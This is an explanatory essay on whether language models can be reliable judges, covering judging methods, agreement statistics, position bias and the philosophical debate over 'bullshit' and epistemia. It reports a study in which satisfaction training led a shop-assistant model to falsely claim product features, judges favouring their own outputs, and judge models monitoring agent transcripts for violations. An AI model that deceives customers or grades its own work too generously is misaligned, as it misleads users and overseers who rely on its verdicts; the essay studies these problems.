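# Could scaling or a change of architecture make language models reliable judges?

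## How language models are used as judges, and how their reliability is measured

A judge model is a language model used to evaluate a text, an answer or a source and return a verdict or a score. Researchers and companies use judge models to grade answers, rank other models, check proofs and rate the credibility of sources. Judge models cost far less than human graders, and since 2023 they have become the usual way to evaluate open-ended machine-generated writing.

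Researchers disagree about how good language models can become as judges. Some hold that a language model only produces statistically plausible text, that this is different from weighing evidence about the world, and that neither larger models nor added tools will change that. Others think judge models' errors are ordinary defects and expect better training to remove them. Both sides cite measured error rates, so this section begins with what a model does when it judges and what the measurements mean.

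### From predicted tokens to a verdict

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is several. Given the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, written p(next token | text so far), where the bar means "given". A program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A full answer takes hundreds or thousands of these steps. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the program always picks the most probable token. At higher settings it sometimes picks less probable ones, so the same question can lead to different verdicts on different runs.

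A model's probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters (the billions of numbers that define it) to raise the probability it gives to the token that came next. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The error is 1.39 if the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.25, 0.69 if it gave 0.5, and zero if it gave 1. This formula doesn't measure whether the text is true. A true belief lowers the error only where it helps to predict what people wrote, and the critics' argument starts from this fact.

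Post-training then changes how the model behaves. In one method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and developers train the model towards the kind people prefer. A second method gives the model problems whose outcome a program can check, such as a calculation with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests, and strengthens whatever led to correct outcomes. This second method has encouraged models to write out long reasoning before they answer. Each step of that reasoning becomes part of the text so far and shapes the tokens that follow.

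A judging call uses the same machinery. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the practice and gave it its first systematic test in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. One small example in the paper shows all the parts of a judging call. Benjamin buys five science-fiction novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each, and the question is how much he pays. Answer A is $115 and answer B is $295. Both are wrong, since the total is $280.

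First, a program fills in a template with the instruction, the question and the two answers, labelled A and B. In paraphrase, the instruction is to be impartial, compare the answers for accuracy and helpfulness, ignore their order and length, explain briefly, and end with A, B or tie. The judge, in this case OpenAI's GPT-4, continues the text. It calculated $100, $90 and $90 correctly, added them up incorrectly to $295, described answer B as accurate and chose B. Finally, the program searched the output for the letter and recorded a win for B.

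Zheng and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the arithmetic problem without the two answers, and it got $280. They conclude that the answers misled the judge. This fits the mechanism, since the figure 295 was already in the text when the model wrote its own total. Answer B is closer to the correct total than answer A, which they do not discuss, so someone could defend the verdict B while rejecting the stated reason for it. A test that records only the letter would not show whether the judge reached its verdict by sound reasoning or by luck.

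### Pairs, single scores and references

The bookstore case is a pairwise comparison, in which the judge sees two answers and names the better one or declares a tie. Pairwise judging is useful because people often find it easier to say which of two things is better than to score either one. However, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Six models make 15 pairs, and fifty make 1,225, and the judge has to compare every pair on every question.

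In single-score judging, the judge sees one answer and rates it, say from 1 to 10, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of models. But two answers of slightly different quality may get the same score, and Zheng and colleagues warn that absolute scores are likely to change more than pairwise results when the judge model is replaced. When they converted GPT-4's single scores into pairwise verdicts, these matched its direct comparisons 97% of the time if cases where either method gave a tie were excluded, and 70% of the time if they were included.

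Reward models are closely related to single-score judges. Developers train them to give answers a numerical score, mostly for use in training other models. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for judges, tests reward models alongside ordinary judge models. Each reward model scores the two answers separately, and the benchmark counts the higher-scoring answer as the model's preference.

Reference-based judging adds a reference solution to the judge's prompt. Zheng and colleagues tested this on ten mathematics questions, each judged with the candidates in both orders, for twenty trials in all. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 trials with the ordinary prompt, and in 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem itself before grading. The number fell to 3 when GPT-4 first solved the problem in a separate call, without seeing the candidates, and its solution was then added to the judging prompt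 as the reference. Twenty trials is a small sample, but the gain must come from keeping the candidates' mistakes away from the judge while it solved the problem, because the reference came from the same model and added no new knowledge. One of the judges in *JudgeBench* uses part of this method, since it is prompted to give its own answer before any analysis of the candidates.

A wrong reference biases every verdict in the same direction, and an essay or a piece of advice has no single correct text to compare it with.

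### Where the verdicts go

Human evaluation gives good verdicts but is expensive and hard to scale. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason judge models replaced human annotators in so many evaluations. Their most visible use is in benchmarks. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes a typical design, in which GPT-4 compares each new model's answers to 500 hard prompts from real users with fixed answers from an older version of GPT-4. The leaderboard then ranks models by aggregating this one judge's preferences.

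*FairJudge* (2026) notes that developers use judges for preference-based alignment as well as for evaluation. In alignment, a judge's verdicts replace the human ratings described above. Errors do more harm in training than on a leaderboard, because if the judge consistently favors, say, confident phrasing, the model being trained learns to produce it.

A third use is oversight. An AI agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, can leave a record too long for people to read in full, and a judge model can check it for violations. Dev and colleagues include this task in their tests. They edit agents' transcripts so that the agent breaks a rule in some and complies in others, then check whether the judge notices.

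Some published statistics about AI also rest on judge models. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used ratings by its own models to estimate that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August. Campbell (2026) reported the figure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public follow three quantities, which are the share of research that AI performs, the oversight of agents and the allocation of computing power. Anthropic (2026) had used a similar method for its January Economic Index report, asking Claude set questions about anonymised transcripts, including how successful Claude had been at the task.

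The accuracy of such a number depends on how well the rater understands what "led" or "successful" means, and rating more tasks will not correct a rater that is too generous. Generosity is a particular concern here because of self-preference, a tendency to score one's own outputs, or those of related models, too highly. Zheng and colleagues tested for this early on and found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human raters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 showed no such effect. They drew no conclusion because the data were limited and the judges also favoured some other models.

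### Agreement and the correction for chance

To test a judge, researchers need a reference label for each item, which is the verdict they treat as correct. The label may come from an expert, a checkable answer or a human preference. The simplest statistic is agreement, the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the label.

Agreement flatters judges, because two raters who pay no attention to the items will still coincide sometimes. Cohen's kappa subtracts this. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement that chance alone would produce,

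κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Chance agreement, p_e, is the product of the two raters' shares for each verdict, summed over all verdicts. If half of the labels are A and half are B, and a judge chooses A in a share q of cases, chance agreement is 0.5q + 0.5(1 − q), which is 0.5 whatever q is. A judge with 85% agreement then has a kappa of (0.85 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.70, which means it achieved 70% of the possible improvement over chance.

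The correction for chance agreement has a larger effect when the labels are uneven. If 70 of 100 answers deserve to fail, a judge that fails all 100 agrees with the labels 70% of the time without distinguishing between any of the answers. Chance agreement is also 1 × 0.70 + 0 × 0.30 = 0.70, so kappa is 0.

A kappa of zero can also result from a flaw in the test. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judge models on three benchmarks. One of them, RewardBench, contains pairs of answers in which people chose one and rejected the other. Its standard loading routine put every chosen answer in slot A, so the correct label was always A. A judge that picks A in a share q of cases agrees with these labels in a share q of cases, and its expected chance agreement is 1 × q, which is also q. The numerator of kappa, observed agreement minus chance agreement, is therefore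 zero for excellent and poor judges alike. When the order was randomised, the same judges had kappas from 0.616 to 0.898.

### Repeatable verdicts and valid ones

Test-retest reliability is a judge's agreement with itself when it judges the same items again. It depends partly on temperature. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

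Low repeatability is a bad sign, but high repeatability is weak evidence that a judge is valid, meaning that its verdicts track the quality they are supposed to measure. A judge that always picks the first answer gives the same verdict every time it is asked, so it would look excellent if only its repeatability were reported. But on a test where the better answer comes first in half of the pairs, it agrees with the labels 50% of the time and has a kappa of 0, which is no better than chance.

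Position bias is a tendency to favour the answer in one slot whatever its content. Always picking the first answer is the extreme case. To measure the bias, testers present every pair of answers twice, once in each order. They can then calculate the flip rate, which is how often the preferred answer changes with the order. Or they can calculate how far the first slot's share of wins is from one half, which gives a number between 0 and 0.5.

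Qwen 3 8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, comes close to the imaginary judge. It was the most repeatable of the models that Norman and colleagues tested for consistency, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992 on one benchmark. Yet it changed its preference on 19% of the pairs there when the order of the answers was swapped, and on 37% of the pairs in *JudgeBench*, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct. These flip rates are enough to show that a highly repeatable judge's verdicts can still depend on the order of the answers. The paper also reports a position bias of 0.192 for the model, the highest of all 21 judges, but tie verdicts probably account for part of that figure. If a judge never declares a tie, flipping on 19% of pairs can move the first slot's share of wins by at most 9.5 percentage points.

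The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, with the answers in a different order each time, and to count a win only if the same answer wins both times. Zheng and colleagues adopted this rule after testing three judges on pairs of very similar answers. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%. The test was harsh, since some of the pairs were hard even for people to tell apart. The rule keeps position bias out of the final tally by counting inconsistent verdicts as ties, but it doesn't show which answer was better in those cases.

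These examples illustrate the difference between bias and variance. Bias is the error that stays the same over repeated verdicts, while variance is the error that averages out. Suppose an essay deserves 6 out of 10, and a judge's scores for it over many runs average 7, with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging 25 independent runs cuts the scatter from 1 to 0.2, but the result still centers on 7, one point too high.

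Voting behaves similarly. If a judge is right about an item in 60% of independent runs, a majority of 25 runs will be right about 85% of the time. If it is right in only 40% of runs, the majority will be right about 15% of the time, so voting makes the judge less accurate on that item. Much of the later argument about fixing judges depends on this, because extra computation reduces variance quite easily but may leave bias unchanged.

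When a judge gives scores, exact agreement can understate its reliability. A judge that scores every answer one point too high never matches the labels, even though it puts the answers in the right order. Testers therefore also report a correlation, which is sensitive to the ordering, and the average size of the error. On student essays graded from 1 to 6, Dev and colleagues report a correlation of 0.960 and a mean error of 0.23 points for GPT-4o.

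Researchers can also test a judge's validity by altering the text it scores. Dev and colleagues start from an answer whose score they know and produce variants. Some variants change only the blank lines and spacing, while others paraphrase the answer or make it longer or shorter with the same content. A sound judge should score all of these like the original. Another variant keeps the answer's topic and structure but breaks the grading rule, which should change the verdict. They also submit exact duplicates to check whether the judge scores the same text consistently. None of the four judges they tried was reliable on every benchmark. On two of the three benchmarks where they altered the layout, those changes reduced reliability the most, more than changes of wording did. However, they used only ten to sixteen items per benchmark, so the study makes a stronger case for the method than for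 any ranking of the judges. On the edited agent transcripts, for example, the weakest judge caught 11 of 16 violations and the other three caught 14 each.

### How far human graders agree

All of these tests depend on reference labels, and the people who write the labels disagree with each other. Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) measured how much graders disagree in *IMProofBench*, a benchmark of research-level mathematical proofs. Normally, the mathematician who wrote a problem grades each model's proof from 0 to 3 and marks particular kinds of error and achievement. For 18 of the questions, several people graded the same answers independently, giving 144 pairs of gradings to compare.

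| What the graders assessed | Agreement between two graders |
|---|---|
| Whether the end result is correct | 93.7% |
| Whether the proof contains incorrect logic | 66.7% |
| Overall grade, within one point | 89.6% |
| Overall grade, exactly the same | 56.2% (kappa 0.40) |

These graders are professionals in a very exact subject, and they nearly always agreed about the final result. But they disagreed about whether the reasoning contained a logical error in a third of cases, excluding those in which a grader marked "not sure". Schmitt and colleagues found one definite cause of the disagreements. The second person to grade a proof sometimes did not know that a theorem the model had cited exists and applies, and so marked a good proof as wrong. The problem writers know their own fields better, so the benchmark's actual labels are probably more reliable than these figures suggest.

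When graders disagree about the correct labels, even a flawless judge can appear to make errors. Suppose two graders each answer a yes-or-no question correctly with probability r, independently of each other. They agree with probability r² + (1 − r)², so 66.7% agreement corresponds to r of about 0.79. A flawless judge tested against one such grader's labels would match them 79% of the time and appear to be wrong on about one item in five. For the end result, on which graders agree 93.7% of the time, the flawless judge would match about 97% of the labels. Independence is a generous assumption, since graders with similar training tend to overlook similar things. When they do, a judge that shares their blind spots can score higher than a flawless one, which is a real possibility for a judge that learned from human ratings.

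The rate at which a judge model agrees with people means little without the rate at which people agree with each other on the same items. Zheng and colleagues reported both, and their paper is the source of the claim, repeated for years, that judge models agree with people about 80% of the time.

People strongly preferred chatbots with post-training to the raw models underneath, but the standard tests, which mostly asked for short factual answers, could hardly tell the two apart. "Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" therefore introduced two ways to measure people's preferences. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories, such as writing, mathematics and role play, in which the second part depends on the reply to the first. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and voted for the better reply. Six models answered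 the MT-Bench questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers. GPT-4 seemed to the researchers a natural substitute for these raters because models of its kind had already been trained on human preferences.

On the first part of the questions, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time, while two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. A judge can exceed the human rate if it always gives the majority's preference, because it then has none of the individual rater's quirks. With two raters agreeing 81% of the time, such a judge would match a single rater up to about 89% of the time, and GPT-4 came fairly close to that. Agreement was higher when the choice was easier, rising from 70% for models of similar strength to nearly 100% for models far apart in strength.

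Both figures exclude ties, which include cases where GPT-4 contradicted itself when the order of the answers changed. Excluding them reduced the number of votes on GPT-4's comparisons from 1,343 to 859. With ties counted, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, and people agreed with each other 63% of the time.

Norman and colleagues returned to the MT-Bench questions in 2026 and found that 85% agreement corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48. Most of the gap arises because their agreement rate omits ties while their kappa includes them, though they attribute it to chance agreement. If the three verdicts were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and 85% agreement would still give a kappa of 0.78. With ties included, the older agreement rate of 66% gives a kappa of 0.49, close to their 0.48, and the human raters' 63% gives about 0.45. On this test, then, a kappa near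 0.5 is roughly what one person achieves in predicting another, so a judge has little room to do better.

The 2023 result is also dated, since GPT-4 has long been superseded and later judges need their own measurements. The raters said which answer they preferred, and a judge can be good at predicting preferences but poor at telling which answer is right. Among the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues compared, Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth by kappa on MT-Bench and twentieth on *JudgeBench*.

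## The argument that language models produce plausible text without judgement

Several philosophers and computer scientists argue that a judge model can predict people's preferences and still miss the right answer because language models have learned what written evaluations look like and produce similar text without evaluating anything. They reserve the word "judgement" for forming a verdict by weighing evidence about the world, with the ability to doubt, revise or withhold it.

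Suppose a student's essay relies on a court ruling from 1987. A teacher who has never heard of the ruling might look for it, fail to find it and mark the essay down, or hold back the grade until the student produces a copy. Another grader might give the essay a high mark because good essays usually cite rulings this way. This grader could be right most of the time, but by the critics' definition would not have judged the essay.

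### Reckoning, bullshit and form without meaning

In his book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes reckoning from judgement. Reckoning means manipulating representations with no commitment to whether the world is the way they represent it. For example, if someone enters too few hours into a payroll program, it calculates the wrong wage without registering that a person has been underpaid. Judgement, for Smith, requires a system that is directed at the world itself. The system must be able to tell an object from a representation of it, and what is actual from what is merely possible, and it must care about the difference because something is at stake. Smith does not say that only humans could do this, but he sees no route to it in current approaches to AI.

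Smith accepts that people often fall short of this standard too. An examiner marking the ninetieth script of the day is probably doing a lot of reckoning. Smith gives no test for telling which tasks need judgement and which need only reckoning, and a user of judge models would want one. Checking a sum surely needs only reckoning, but grading a eulogy may need more.

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, argued in 2024 that ChatGPT produces bullshit. They took the term from Harry Frankfurt, who held that a liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter pays no attention to it. Frankfurt also wrote that "bullshit need not be false", in a passage reproduced in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*.

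Hicks, Humphries and Slater distinguish hard bullshit, where the speaker intends to mislead people about what he is doing, from soft bullshit, where he is merely indifferent to truth. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths. If it has some, they come from its design, and its developers designed it to produce text that passes for human writing. Its answers may well be right more often than chance, since people write more true sentences than false ones, but that would not show any concern for truth.

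Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, thinks the first branch is too easy to satisfy. The wind in the trees has no intention of conveying truths either, but nobody calls it a bullshitter, because it isn't a speaker. She therefore leaves mental states out of her definition, so that a model bullshits when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. This replaces a question about minds with one about procedures, which is much easier to investigate.

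Her example is a question she put to ChatGPT in October 2023, about the time the former British prime minister John Major fell in a pond. She knew of no such event. ChatGPT replied that it had happened at a garden party in the summer of 1992 and that Major was soaked but smiling. When she asked again a month later, it replied that there was no record of the incident. Other users could still get the false story, so the problem had not gone away, but the second reply shows what a check would achieve. On Fisher's definition, a model that checks its answers is no longer bullshitting, even if it relies on poor sources and its answer is false.

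In an older argument, *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) argued that a system trained only on form cannot, even in principle, learn meaning. Form is the marks or sounds, and the paper defines meaning as the relation between form and what someone intends to communicate with it. In the paper's illustration, which *The Octopus Test for Large Language Model AIs* retells, two English speakers on separate desert islands send each other messages by telegraph. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and starts to answer in place of one of the islanders. It manages small talk well, but when the other islander asks for help with an angry bear, the octopus, which has never come across a bear or a stick, has nothing useful to send.

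Bender and Koller define a language model as any system trained *only* to predict strings of text. Today's judge models also go through post-training, which adds information that was not in the strings. Even if Bender and Koller are right about the systems they defined, their conclusion does not necessarily apply to these models.

### Seven fault lines and epistemia

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc gave the fullest version of the critics' case in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025). They divide human judgement into seven stages, match each stage to a part of a language model's operation, and call each difference a fault line.

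| Fault line | The claimed difference |
|---|---|
| Grounding | People start from perception and social experience, while a model starts from text. |
| Parsing | People see a situation with objects and intentions in it, while a model receives a string cut into tokens. |
| Experience | People use remembered events, learned concepts and an intuitive grasp of physics and of other minds, while a model uses statistical associations. |
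| Motivation | Emotions and goals direct human thinking, while a model has no aims of its own. |
| Causality | People reason about causes and about what would otherwise have happened, while a model relies on correlations in text. |
| Metacognition | People notice when they are unsure and can suspend judgement, while a model must always produce an output. |
| Value | A person's verdict expresses commitments and has consequences for that person, while a model's verdict is a prediction that costs it nothing. |

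The claims that a model has no aims of its own and loses nothing by a mistake are about what a model is, and no accuracy score could confirm or refute them. Researchers can test the claims that a model cannot reason about causes or notice its own uncertainty, because those are about what it can do. Some of the paper's evidence concerns such abilities, including studies in which models did much worse on hypothetical causal questions or had trouble recognising sarcasm. These results describe the models tested at the time, and later models may do better.

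Quattrociocchi and his co-authors call the outcome epistemia, in which plausible language replaces evaluation. The word comes from an experiment on news credibility that he had published with other colleagues earlier that year. For example, someone asks whether a source is trustworthy, receives a fluent verdict, and feels they know the answer, although nobody has checked the source.

It is less clear where they think the fault lies. The December paper calls epistemia an architectural phenomenon, not a psychological quirk. But Quattrociocchi's *Scientific American* article for general readers, "What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence", describes it as a flaw in how people interpret the models. People could correct a flaw in interpretation by reading more carefully, but that would not remove a flaw in the architecture.

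### The argument in five premises

Most of what these writers say against judge models fits into five premises, though they use different terms and none of them sets out the argument in exactly this form.

1. A language model's output is a sample from a learned probability distribution over text.
2. Training rewards fit to text, not truth.
3. So nothing inside the model separates true continuations from false ones.
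4. Judgement needs that separation, and it also needs contact with the world, stakes and the ability to withhold a verdict.
5. Larger models, retrieval (finding documents and adding them to the prompt) and tools leave all this unchanged.

If all five premises are true, language models do not judge, and adding scale, retrieval or tools will not change that. The last premise makes the argument a claim about a fundamental limit, meaning a limit that no further improvement of these stated kinds can remove. Quattrociocchi and colleagues blame the present architecture, so their argument leaves open whether a model with a different architecture could judge.

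#### What sampling leaves open

The first premise is true, but sampling is only the last step, and we can't learn from it how the model arrived at the probabilities. In the sum that misled GPT-4, Benjamin's books cost $100, $90 and $90. One system might give 280 a high probability because similar sums in its training data ended that way, and another because it added up the three numbers. Both would then sample from a distribution. Setting the temperature to 0 removes the randomness from the choice, but it doesn't give a model judgement.

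Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe text generation as a random walk on a graph, where the nodes are tokens and the edges carry the probability of moving from one token to the next. Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, find this too crude. The probability of the next token depends on all the preceding text, processed through many layers of computation, rather than on a fixed table of transitions between words.

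The formula in the December paper takes the whole preceding text into account, so the nodes of its graph should strictly be entire texts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible texts 1,000 tokens long is 100,000 to the power of 1,000, or 10^5,000. A training set of 100 trillion (10^14) tokens covers a vanishingly small share of them. Almost every long text that a model receives is therefore new to it, so it cannot look up what usually comes next and has to compute the probabilities from something more general. The random walk does not settle whether that includes some assessment of truth, which is the point in dispute.

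#### What training rewards

The second premise is right about the goal of pretraining, but fit and truth are connected. Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, gives the example "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and", where the most probable next word also makes the sentence true. He compares a language model to a compass, which responds only to a magnetic field and yet helps people find geographic north.

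The comparison with a compass is a good one, partly because compasses err in predictable ways. A compass points away from true north by an angle that varies from place to place, and it is useless close to the magnetic pole. A model's probabilities should likewise be a good guide to the truth on subjects where people have written a lot and mostly got it right, but a bad one where people keep repeating the same mistake or have written very little.

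*The Polite Liar* (2025) extends the premise to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human raters reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, so the paper argues that "truth carries no gradient" in this training, meaning that nothing pushes the model towards truth. This seems too strong, because a rater who knows the right answer will usually mark down a wrong one. The argument is more convincing for questions that the rater cannot check.

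*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested such a case. In a simulated shop, an assistant had product information that the customer could not see, and the customer wanted a particular feature. The researchers controlled what information the assistant had about the cheapest item. They compared Llama-3-8b, a small model from Meta, before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. Before this training, the model claimed that the item had the feature in 11.8% of cases where its information showed the opposite, and in 20.9% of cases where it had no information either way. After the training, the figures were 67.9% and 84.5%.

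Liang and colleagues also turned Frankfurt's idea into a number. For each statement they recorded p, the probability that the model gave to the statement being true in a multiple-choice question, and y, which is 1 if the model told the customer that the statement was true and 0 if it told the customer the opposite. The Bullshit Index is then

BI = 1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between p and y. If the model asserts what it considers probable and denies the rest, r is close to 1 and the index is close to 0. A consistent liar has an r close to −1 and so also an index close to 0, which agrees with Frankfurt's view that liars pay attention to the truth. An index of 1 means that the model's claims have no linear relation to its own probabilities.

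Training for satisfaction raised the index by 0.285, more than a quarter of the scale. This supports the critics' view of what human ratings can do, but it also counts against the idea that indifference is built into every language model, because the index could not have risen if it had started at its maximum of 1. The result comes from small models, and the researchers used another language model to sort the assistant's claims, so the evidence depends on that model's judgement.

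The premise fits training on checked outcomes worst of all, because that training rewards neither plausible wrong answers nor resemblance to human writing. Hicks, Humphries and Slater briefly considered plans to train models in step-by-step reasoning. They doubted that this would completely solve the problem, and added that the result might be some broader form of AI instead of a large language model. If such systems don't count as large language models, the thesis survives but applies to fewer and fewer of the systems that people use.

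Still, rewarding checked outcomes doesn't make judge models reliable in every case. A model can reach a correct result through bad reasoning and be rewarded anyway. Much of what judge models grade, such as essays, advice and the credibility of sources, has no outcome that a program could check.

#### Whether anything inside separates true from false

The third premise does not follow from the first two, although the critics present it as a consequence of them. Knowing what training rewards is not enough to tell us what a model contains afterwards. People's writing includes corrected homework, retractions, court findings and long arguments in which somebody turns out to be wrong. A model with some internal measure of whether a statement is true would predict such text better than a model without one, so training a model only to predict text could produce that measure. Researchers have tried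 to find out whether it has by looking inside models.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that there is "no internal symmetry break" between truthful and false continuations, since the program draws both from the same distribution. But outcomes drawn from the same distribution can have different probabilities, as when a loaded die favours sixes over ones. The question is whether the probability a model gives a continuation depends on whether it is true, and not just on how familiar it sounds.

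Liang and colleagues interpret the change in their shop assistant as a loss of commitment to reporting the truth, not as confusion about what the truth was, because the model's claims no longer matched the probabilities it gave when asked directly. If they are right, the model's output was a poor guide to information it still had. The experiment is only weak evidence about judgement, however, because the product information was in the prompt. It tests whether a model is faithful to a text it has been given, and rating the credibility of an unfamiliar source requires more than that.

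#### What judgement requires

The fourth premise combines several requirements that matter for different reasons. The ability to withhold a verdict matters for accuracy. Suppose a judge gives 1,000 verdicts, of which 800 are right. If it instead withholds 200 of them, and 150 of those would have been wrong, it is right on 750 of the remaining 800, or about 94%. If it picks the 200 at random, its accuracy stays at about 80%.

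Even if a model must always produce an output, it need not always produce a verdict, because a judge model can return "cannot tell" whenever its instructions allow that answer. Quattrociocchi and colleagues make the better objection that a phrase like "I'm not sure" is just more text and does not reflect any internal signal of confidence. If they are right, a judge's abstentions would be no better than the random ones in the example. Researchers can test this by counting how many errors the abstentions prevent.

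A thermometer measures temperature well without having any stake in it. Having something at stake makes people more careful, but it also leads them to flatter a powerful author or defend a verdict they have already announced, so its effect on accuracy could go either way. Stakes clearly matter for responsibility. If a student loses a university place because of a wrong grade, someone has to hear the appeal, answer for the mistake and put it right, and a model cannot take on that role.

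Smith's practical advice is also about responsibility. He says people should use systems without judgement only where they are prepared to take responsibility for every inference the systems make and every piece of data the systems use. A school could follow this advice by keeping a teacher responsible for every grade, and still find that a language model grades more accurately than the teacher.

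#### Scale, retrieval and tools

On the last premise, Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that scale improves fluency and coverage but gives a model no access to the facts. They call retrieval, tools and external memory "partial mitigations rather than epistemic solutions", and warn that these can make the output more persuasive while leaving it unclear who is responsible. Hicks, Humphries and Slater raise a similar objection to connecting a chatbot to a database, because the model still writes its query by producing likely text. The query may be wrong, or the model may misinterpret the result.

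All of that can happen, but if a judge model grades a piece of code by running it on fifty tests and reading the results, its verdict now depends on what the code did. The model might misreport the results, but researchers can measure how often it does. On Fisher's definition, the system is no longer bullshitting, because it assessed the code before it answered.

A critic could reply that the language model works as before and only the system around it has changed. That may be true, but people who rely on the verdicts rely on the whole system. Researchers need to measure how much tools and larger models improve the verdicts, because they cannot deduce it from a premise about how text generation works.

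### Cabitza and Colombo's reply

In a July 2026 paper, Cabitza and Colombo also focus on whether to assess the model or the whole system. They object that Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare a person who has a body, a history, colleagues and institutions with a bare language model, without the retrieval, instructions, interface, users and organisations that surround it in practice. If the comparison includes the person's supports but leaves out the model's, a wide gap between them is partly a result of that setup.

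They also think the comparison makes people look more reliable than they are, since people often infer causes from correlations, misread social situations and express too much confidence. Medicine and science are reliable largely because of the safeguards around individuals, such as written records, replication, adversarial review and procedural checks. A telescope does not see as an astronomer does, and a database has no memories of its own life, yet both are indispensable to producing knowledge. On this view, a language model can contribute to reliable judgement without containing every stage of human judgement itself.

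Their main example compares two clinicians. One consults a general-purpose language model by itself. The other uses the same model in a system that finds the relevant passages of an accredited guideline, shows them separately from the model's summary and displays any conflicts between the sources. She must also verify and countersign each statement before it enters the medical record. The model may work the same way in both cases, but the second clinician can trace a claim to its source and dispute it, and everyone knows who is responsible for it. A theory based only on the model's internal workings would not account for this difference.

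Cabitza and Colombo nevertheless accept that epistemia is a serious danger. They agree that a language model has no lived experience, no purposes of its own and no responsibility for what follows from its output, and they say that retrieval and tools do not turn it into a human-like subject. They call the seven fault lines genuine asymmetries. They also support many of the same safeguards as the critics, including human review, clear sources and room for the system to abstain. They disagree with the critics about whether these facts settle the standing of everything people do with a model.

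Cabitza and Colombo report no measurements of how the two arrangements in their example of the clinicians would perform, and a hurried clinician might countersign without reading. In the example a person looks at every statement, but many judge models rank models for leaderboards or supply ratings for training, where they may return many thousands of verdicts that nobody reads one by one. The surrounding practice then consists of a test against reference labels, a rule for swapping the order of the answers and perhaps an occasional audit. If the quality of a verdict depends on the practice around it, as Cabitza and Colombo believe, these uses need better practices before this reply can do much to justify them.

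### Process and performance

Much of this dispute is easier to follow if we separate claims about process (how a verdict comes about) from claims about performance (how often the verdicts are right, and in which cases). Quattrociocchi and colleagues mainly make a claim about process. They write that epistemia "does not depend on error rates" and persists even when a system's outputs are accurate and calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

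Their thesis alone therefore does not predict that judge models will give unreliable verdicts. That prediction also requires the assumption that plausible verdicts are often wrong in the cases the judge will face. This may well be true for some tasks, but it needs its own evidence.

The tests that Quattrociocchi and colleagues propose raise the same problem. The tests would examine whether a system expresses uncertainty and abstains when it should, and whether its conclusions still hold when familiar correlations fail. These are all sensible tests of behaviour, and a model that passed them would deserve more trust as a judge. Yet by their own account epistemia would persist, because the model would still be producing text without forming beliefs.

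Quattrociocchi's best illustration of the process claim, in Scientific American, is a doctor who has never encountered a human body but has read millions of patient reports and learned how a diagnosis usually sounds. The doctor's explanations are fluent and reassuring, but Quattrociocchi expects that patients who discovered the truth would lose something essential to their trust.

They probably would, and at first they would be right to. But they would also want to know how often the doctor's past diagnoses had been correct. Case reports contain test results, responses to treatment and autopsy findings, so someone who had read millions of them would have learned a lot about disease, not only about how doctors write. This doctor would probably do well on cases that resemble the written record, and less well where a diagnosis depends on things reports tend to leave out, such as how an abdomen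 feels under the hand, or where the profession has consistently made the same mistake. A hospital could test this by comparing the doctor with colleagues on cases where the true diagnosis later became known.

The doctor analogy also fits some judging tasks better than others. A patient report leaves out things about the patient, but a mathematical proof is entirely on the page, so a judge who has only ever read mathematics has still had direct contact with what it is judging. Rating a news outlet is more like diagnosing a patient, because the outlet's reliability depends on events and editorial practices that the text the judge reads may not reveal.

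A second thought experiment shows when a difference in process would affect performance. Two judges check whether the references in student essays are genuine. Anna looks up every reference and occasionally makes a mistake. Ben has learned what genuine references look like and judges them by their appearance. On a large set of old essays, in which nearly all the references that look genuine are genuine, each judges 95% of the references correctly. No statistic based only on their accuracy on these essays could distinguish them.

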